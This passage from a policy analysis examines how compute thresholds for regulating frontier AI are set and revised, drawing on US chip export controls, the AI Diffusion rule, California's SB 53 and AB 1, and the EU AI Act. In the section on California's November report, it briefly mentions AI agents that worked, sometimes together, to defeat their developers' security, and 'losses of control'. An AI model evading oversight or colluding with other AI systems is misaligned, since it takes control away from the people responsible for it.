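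The new rule left the 2023 thresholds in place. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more still needs a license, and the 21,000 figure only determines whether an exporter has a realistic chance of getting one. Chips between the two levels are therefore controlled but potentially for sale. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, within half a percent of the new limit. Officials apparently chose that limit to accommodate two chips, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had adapted a chip's design to an existing threshold.

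To protect American customers, an exporter must show that its sales to China won't delay orders in the United States, and its shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American users. For security, the Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that exporters sending the same chips to China from abroad still face a presumption of denial.

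Trump said the policy would support jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". His argument has some support, because Nvidia was by then selling chips about two and a half times as fast as the H200. But an H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, which had needed a license eight months earlier. Improvements in chips alone can't explain such a large jump so quickly.

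It was also unclear whether China wanted the H200. Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said China was rejecting the chip.

### November 2026: who uses the chip

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip can rent one in another country. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a license for chips going to overseas data centers that supply significant volumes of computing to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. Exporters also need licenses to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the chips might be diverted from there, although American-owned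 companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Chips are still measured the same way, but the added conditions concern who owns the customer, where the data center is and what the computing is for. The exemption for recommender systems is in effect a short list of exempt uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further change, which requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips belong in the strictest tier. The rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut this when the chip's designer isn't on an approved list. The company bears the burden of proof, as it does under the EU's AI Act.

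Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS (2026) presented it as a response to the growth of cloud computing, which makes it easier to use American chips from abroad. BIS had already raised the problem of remote access three years earlier, when it cited Chinese companies operating data centers outside China in its 2023 rule and asked for comments on regulating cloud providers.

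### The AI Diffusion rule and its rising line

The chip rules are meant to limit which models a country can train. A company can get around them by obtaining a trained model, since the weights are a file that fits on a few disks. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added model weights to the list of controlled goods. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

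The definition of a controlled model had three parts:

1. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the number in the 2023 executive order.
2. It excluded models whose weights anyone could download.
3. It exempted closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were weaker than the best open ones.

The third part made the threshold rise automatically. If the best open model scores 70 on some measure of ability, a closed model that scores 65 can be exported freely, but one that scores 80 needs a license. When a company publishes an open model that scores 85, the closed model that scored 80 is no longer controlled.

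Setting the threshold at the best open model builds the lower bound from the 1995 study into the definition. Nobody can track an open model, so controlling weaker models would burden exporters without denying a foreign government any capability. Referring directly to the best open model also avoids the estimates and waiting periods of the 1990s.

A relative definition makes more sense for export controls than it did in the summit declarations. A dangerous model stays dangerous after a rival overtakes it, but an export control fails once the people it is meant to exclude can download an equivalent.

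The definition of a controlled model has weaknesses even as an export control. Anyone can raise the threshold by publishing a strong model, including a Chinese company that wants American models decontrolled. The definition also treats a developer that sends a private copy to one foreign customer more strictly than one that publishes the weights for the whole world. Few companies would give away their best model to avoid a license application, but the definition still gives them an incentive to choose the wider release.

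The word "weaker" also needs a definition. If models are compared by training compute, an efficient open model does not raise the threshold, however capable it is. If they are compared by test scores, someone has to choose the tests, and the choice matters because a closed model may be better than every open one at hacking but worse at everything else.

### The rescission

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but GAO notes that companies had until 15 May to comply, with some provisions delayed until 2026. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

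BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The tiers determined how many chips a country could buy. These objections were mostly about chips and diplomacy, and none concerned whether 10^26 operations, or the best open model, was the right threshold for controlling models.

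The definition was never really tested, because no known model had exceeded 10^26 operations when BIS published it. Any threshold at that level would have excluded most of Anthropic's 2026 models and, among the four test models, covered only the weather forecaster (C).

BIS sent a replacement for the rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew the replacement in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the original rule, which was still on the books.

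The unenforced Diffusion rule had also moved a 2023 license requirement, for chips going to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, to a different part of the regulations. Exporters therefore asked whether the requirement still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that BIS confirmed it did, about a year after announcing that it would rescind the Diffusion rule. The November 2026 rule rescinded the Diffusion rule, 18 months after that announcement.

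No general definition of a controlled model has replaced it. When the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026, it named the two models, much as the first supercomputer controls had listed machines by name.

### What the chip rules suggest about other thresholds

Companies design chips to stay under export control thresholds. Nvidia set the H800's connection speed at two thirds of the 2022 limit and the H20's total processing performance (TPP) 32 points below the 2023 limit. This was legal and easy to predict, because engineers can see from a published threshold exactly what they may sell. AI developers could similarly design models to stay under a compute threshold.

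Adding a measure to a chip rule tends to close one gap and leave another. The 2022 rule combined performance with connection speed, and Nvidia slowed the connections. The 2023 rule replaced connection speed with density, and Nvidia's H20 complied while offering fast connections and fast memory. The 2026 rules count memory and remote use. Each revision reduced what Chinese companies could easily buy, until decisions in 2025 and 2026 reversed part of that for other reasons. A regulator that adds a test of reinforcement learning or distillation to a compute threshold should expect a similar sequence, with some benefit at each step.

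Corrections took about a year. The A800, the H800's predecessor, was on the market within weeks of the 2022 rule, and BIS tightened the rule twelve months later. The H20 reached customers in early 2024, and the government restricted it in April 2025. This was fast by BIS's own standards, since it put both chip rules into effect within weeks and asked for comments afterwards. It said a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. A legislature will usually be slower because it has to pass an amendment.

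These lessons may not apply to AI models, because models are harder to measure than chips. An engineer can measure a chip's arithmetic speed to within a few percent and get the same result next year. Nobody can measure a model's abilities that reliably, because the score depends on how hard the tester tries. The number of operations used to train a model also can't be determined from its weights.

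The contrast between chips and models is smaller than it looks. Until 2026 the chip definition did not rely on laboratory tests. Both rules used the highest speed that the maker claimed in a manual or brochure, and BIS required laboratory tests only for the chips it agreed to consider for China. More importantly, these tests measure arithmetic speed, while officials care about how much a chip helps someone train or run powerful models. TPP measures arithmetic speed precisely, but that speed only partly determines how useful a chip is for this work, which is why the H20 caused trouble. Training compute likewise only partly determines how powerful a model is.

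The remaining differences between chips and models mostly make models harder to regulate. An inspector can buy an H20 and check its specifications, but to check a model, the inspector has to trust the developer's records or question its cloud provider. Stolen weights can be copied without limit, unlike a smuggled chip, so a model that falls below the threshold may do more damage than a chip that does. New chips take years to design, but a developer can release an improved model every few weeks, so a one-year delay in correcting a definition matters more for models.

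Model thresholds are usually harder than chip thresholds to stay below without losing performance. Nvidia gave up relatively little by slowing the H800's connections, since its customers could program around the slower speed. A developer that stops training early to stay below a threshold usually gets a weaker model, unless it has found a more efficient method.

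## Who may move the line, and in which direction

By the end of 2026, critics had two complaints about the threshold of 10^26 operations. Some said it would soon cover a couple of hundred models instead of the intended handful, which is a reason to raise it. Others said it missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, which is a reason to lower it. People want different things from the threshold, which explains both this disagreement and most of the shifts since 2023.

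### Two purposes

A legislature that wants special rules for only the few most advanced models, regardless of their capabilities, has to raise its threshold as the largest training runs grow. If those runs grow 4.5-fold a year, slightly faster than Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, they grow tenfold in about 18 months (log 10 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years).

If the legislature wants to cover every model with some dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold has to fall over time. Better methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a model with that ability. If methods become three times as efficient each year, that number falls to a tenth after about 25 months.

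The table starts both thresholds at 10^26 in February 2025, when Grok 3 passed that number.

| Date | Threshold that follows the largest runs | Threshold that follows a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| February 2026 | 4.5×10^26 | 3.3×10^25 |
| December 2026 | 1.6×10^27 | 1.3×10^25 |
| February 2028 | 9×10^27 | 3.7×10^24 |
| February 2030 | 1.8×10^29 | 4×10^23 |

The gap between a compute threshold that tracks the largest training runs and one that tracks a fixed level of capability widens by a factor of 13.5 every year. If a state law still uses 10^26 operations in December 2026, its threshold will be 16 times too low to capture only the largest runs and seven or eight times too high to capture every model as capable as Grok 3. Updating the number more often won't help until someone chooses between these two aims.

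Both rates are uncertain. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, written shortly after the governor signed SB 53, uses a historical estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes about four and a half years, so the threshold for a fixed ability would fall less than half as fast as in the table.

A threshold that rises with the largest training runs can also miss the models it is meant to cover. A threshold of 1.6×10^27 operations would probably exempt nearly every Claude model, since most of those released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 to train. A legislature that wants to cover the leading models has to look at what models can do, and use compute only to establish a presumption, as the EU does.

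A threshold that keeps falling to cover the same ability eventually becomes unworkable. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 4×10^23 operations costs about $400,000, so thousands of firms could afford one, and no regulator could examine them all in any depth. American export officials had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they raised the limit on computers partly because they could no longer track the weaker ones. Some abilities also become less dangerous as defenses improve. A legislature might reasonably lower the threshold for a few years, then stop and rely on measures such as patching hospital software.

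### Ways of changing a threshold

Governments have used or proposed six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Example | Speed | Predictability for developers | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in a statute | SB 53 | Usually a year or more | High | Elected legislature votes on it |
| Interim number in an order | 2023 US order | Immediate | Low around elections | President alone decides |
| Delegated act | EU, Article 51(3) | Months | Fairly high | Parliament or Council can block it |
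| Agency rule | SB 1047, from 2027 | Months to years | Fairly high, unless a court intervenes | Depends on clear authority from the legislature |
| Yearly recommendations | California, Section 22757.14 | As slow as a statute | High | Legislature keeps the decision |
| Line that adjusts itself | AI Diffusion rule | Immediate | Low | Officials approve the formula, competitors move the line |

Statutes are slow to pass because opponents have many chances to stop them. *Legal Considerations* argues that in return, a statutory definition gains democratic legitimacy and resilience, since several of the legal challenges that can defeat an agency's definition don't work against a statute. The delay varies a good deal, and New York replaced its whole definition within about three months.

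The interim threshold in the 2023 executive order lasted only until a new president took office in January 2025, so developers couldn't rely on it for later training runs. California's vetoed SB 1047 was designed to be more durable. It would have set the threshold at 10^26 operations until January 1, 2027, after which the state's Government Operations Agency would have chosen the number. If the agency adopted nothing, the old number would have stayed in force. The agency could have changed only the compute figures, because the bill fixed the cost condition at $100 million and didn't let the agency replace compute with another measure.

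Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and add benchmarks and indicators. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and can extend that by three more. The article gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford a large training run, which is a reason to raise it if the category should stay small. The clause therefore supports a move in either direction, though its stated aim, that the thresholds reflect the state of the art, leans towards moving them with the most advanced models.

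### What American courts allow agencies to do

An American agency has more technical staff than a legislature and can update a definition without a vote, but the process can be slow. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed change, take comments, answer them, and then wait at least 30 to 60 days after publishing the final rule. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did when it waived the 30-day wait for its October 2023 chip rule. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline.

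The courts are a further obstacle. Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a principle called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so an agency's reading now prevails only if the judge finds it persuasive.

*Legal Considerations* uses electric motors to illustrate the difference. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The department won in 2011 because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better. If Congress regulated "frontier models" under a loose definition and an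 agency set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a developer whose model used 4×10^25 could sue on much the same grounds.

Congress can avoid most of this by expressly telling an agency to define the term and keep it up to date, as the 2023 order told the Commerce Department to do. Two other doctrines could still cause trouble:

- **Major questions.** Courts won't read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted it. Suppose an agency used a compute threshold for ten years, then switched to a capability test because a new kind of AI needed little compute. A skeptical court might find that Congress had never clearly authorized the switch.
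- **Nondelegation.** Congress may not hand over its power to legislate, but a statute passes if it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. Some commentators expect a stricter test, under which Congress would have to make the main policy decisions itself.

A statute that stated its purpose would help with both doctrines. The purpose could be to cover the most capable models in existence, or to cover any model that gives a novice serious help with a pathogen. Either is a policy decision that an agency could turn into numbers, and either would also establish which way the agency should move them. These doctrines limit federal agencies. State courts apply their own rules to state agencies, so California has more freedom than Congress to delegate.

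### Lines that adjust themselves

A threshold can also move without anyone amending the definition. The AI Diffusion rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so its threshold would have risen with each strong open release. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could be expected to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If efficiency tripled each year, its threshold would have fallen to roughly 10^25 operations by the end of 2026. Someone would still have had to calculate the current figure, and *Legal Considerations* points out that if a federal statute used this wording without authorizing an agency to do so, developers could challenge any figure the agency announced.

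Governments could also base the category on what regulators know. American chemicals law requires a license to manufacture any substance not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. A similar law for AI would cover unfamiliar models and stop covering each one once officials understood it. This fits the original worry that nobody knows what the next frontier model can do. Officials would need a way to decide when they understood a model well enough, and the law should still cover models they have confirmed are dangerous.

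A legislature could also write a schedule into the law, for example dividing the threshold by three every January. Developers would know the figure years ahead, and the legislature would vote on it only once. But an error in the rate would compound. After five years, a threefold rate divides the threshold by 243, while the Reason Foundation's rate divides it by about 13. A schedule whose rate an agency could correct every couple of years would limit the error, and may be the best compromise for a compute threshold.

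### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions and make recommendations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The statute sets an aim for each of three definitions. "Frontier model" should identify foundation models at the leading edge of the field, "frontier developer" the companies that are themselves at that edge, and "large frontier developer" those among them with ample resources.

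These instructions tie the threshold to the most advanced models. If training runs keep growing, a department that followed the instructions literally would recommend a higher threshold, and would have no obvious reason to keep covering a model that had fallen behind but was still dangerous.

The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but under the final law a change requires another bill. The Reason Foundation doubted that the department could persuade the legislature to act as often as necessary. The process will at least normally give developers months of warning before a threshold changes.

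The first review has limited evidence to draw on. The California Department of Technology accepted public input only until June 1, 2026, before that summer's break-outs and six months before Anthropic revealed how little compute most of its 2026 models had used. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. But developers have to publish transparency reports only for models above 10^26 operations, so the law produces little information about models just below that line. The department would need that information to judge whether to lower the line. California's list of reports due from its agencies, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed on this subject by August 2026.

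### The November report

In September 2026, without waiting for the department, Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its preamble cited apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security. The order convened four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House official, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Government Operations Agency, which would have set the thresholds under SB 1047, consulted them and published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18.

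The report's recommendations, as the Governor of California summarized them, differ in scope. The state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Independent oversight would apply to "powerful" models, and emergency shutdown powers to "dangerous" systems. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

Standards that apply to every company can't be very demanding, unless the state is willing to require independent testing even from a firm that makes a spelling checker. "Powerful" and "dangerous" still need definitions, and the two terms could easily cover different models. Model D, trained on biological sequences, might be dangerous without being powerful in any general sense.

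### AB 1

On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, California lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills (Focal News, 2026, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*). The most important for the definition is AB 1, the ASSURE Act, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would rewrite SB 53 and lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*). Washenko (2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*) reported that it would cover more companies and more of the development process.

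AB 1 would also change the size test. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's official summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill reserves the strongest duties for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would close a gap in SB 53, whose revenue test leaves a well-funded start-up without sales in the lower tier.

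AB 1 also adds duties, which makes the position of the boundary matter more:

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Strictest duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Reporting deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |
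| Outside oversight of large developers | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside the company |
| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can issue orders |

Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. The wider definition of an incident would include the summer's losses of control.

Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, thinks that it and a companion bill carry out the November report's recommendations and in places go further. But AB 1 is narrower in scope than the report, because it covers only frontier developers and sets no baseline for everyone else. Its official summary describes these developers as the companies that train the most advanced models, a definition that would follow the leading models upward. Its threshold instead moves down, as it must to track a fixed level of danger. The description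 and the threshold are compatible for now, because some of the most advanced models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. They will conflict later, when models above 10^25 are common and few of them are among the most advanced.

AB 1 would cover Model A, the general agent, whose developer would almost certainly exceed the spending limit. It would miss Model B, the distilled copy, because its 4×10^24 operations fall below the new threshold. It would also miss Model D and, if the bill keeps SB 53's definition of a foundation model, Model C, the weather forecaster. This result is a clear improvement on SB 53, which covers none of the four, and matches the result for systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

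The threshold may be out of date by the time it applies. An ordinary California statute that passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of each house vote to make it urgent. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations when Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill would take about 3×10^24 by then. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

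The companion bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to self-improving AI, and the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the bill as aimed at the five fastest-moving labs. A ranking always covers the same number of companies, so it never becomes over-inclusive the way a compute threshold does. But whether a company is covered depends on how fast its rivals are moving, and the bill would still cover only five labs if twenty were moving dangerously fast.

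### Do these rules favor the incumbents?

In June 2026, six months before AB 1, Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. When a leading company asks for regulation, critics tend to suspect that it wants to burden its competitors.

The suspicion has some logic. A company with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations already has a safety framework, lawyers and a reporting system, so covering its smaller models costs relatively little. A rival whose best model took 5×10^25 would have to build all of this from scratch. Fixed costs also take up a larger share of small budgets. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take about 4% of a $120 million research budget and 0.05% of a $10 billion one.

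Several points count against the charge. Sam McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A rival that falls between the two thresholds and sells in Europe already has duties under the AI Act. AB 1 also spares smaller developers the heaviest requirements, so a firm that trains one model for $10 million would stay in the lower tier if it spent little more on research. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that the bills meaningfully restrict only frontier labs, leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worse off than companies outside the category.

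That reply is convincing for SB 27, whose caps would slow the leaders directly. It is less convincing for AB 1, under which a company spending $90 million a year would have a reason not to spend more than $100 million. Legislators could weaken that incentive by phasing in duties above the limit. The charge about incumbents would be much stronger against a threshold of 10^25 with no size test, since the number of developers above it keeps growing.

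### A federal definition

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to take over defining frontier AI. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to consult industry, develop a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly. The think tank sees no strong technical basis for the current thresholds. It prefers the EU's arrangement, in which the Commission can change the threshold itself, to California's yearly reassessment.

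A civilian body that published its criteria would improve on the present federal test, which the National Security Agency keeps classified. But the Center for Data Innovation's proposal would still require a choice of purpose, because the center wants the category to be based on dangerous capabilities and also to contain relatively few models. Once two hundred models have those capabilities, the center would have to give up one of these aims. A definition that the body could change freely would also need very clear authority from Congress to survive in court.

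The argument for a single federal definition is easier to accept. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for instance, has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on any one model, according to the Reason Foundation. If ten states each wrote their own test, a company could count as a frontier developer in some of them and not in others.

Some in Washington want to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House put a moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's spending package, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't override a state law by itself. The Great American AI Act, the House draft, would freeze state laws for three years and use the threshold of 10^26 operations.

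A freeze would block AB 1, and three years is a long time to keep a threshold fixed. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would improve 27-fold over that period, so an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take under 4×10^24 at the end, about the size of Model B. Newsroom America reported that Newsom has asked Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal floor would let states lower the threshold further when Congress was slow, but companies would lose the uniformity that is the main reason for a federal law.

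Section 22757.14 of California's law already requires the state's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of the state's law. The 2026 executive order is probably neither a law nor a regulation, and the department could not align with a classified benchmark anyway. But if Congress enacted a threshold of 10^26 operations without blocking state laws, the department might have to recommend that number to a legislature that had just chosen 10^25, unless it could show that the purpose of the state's law required the lower threshold.
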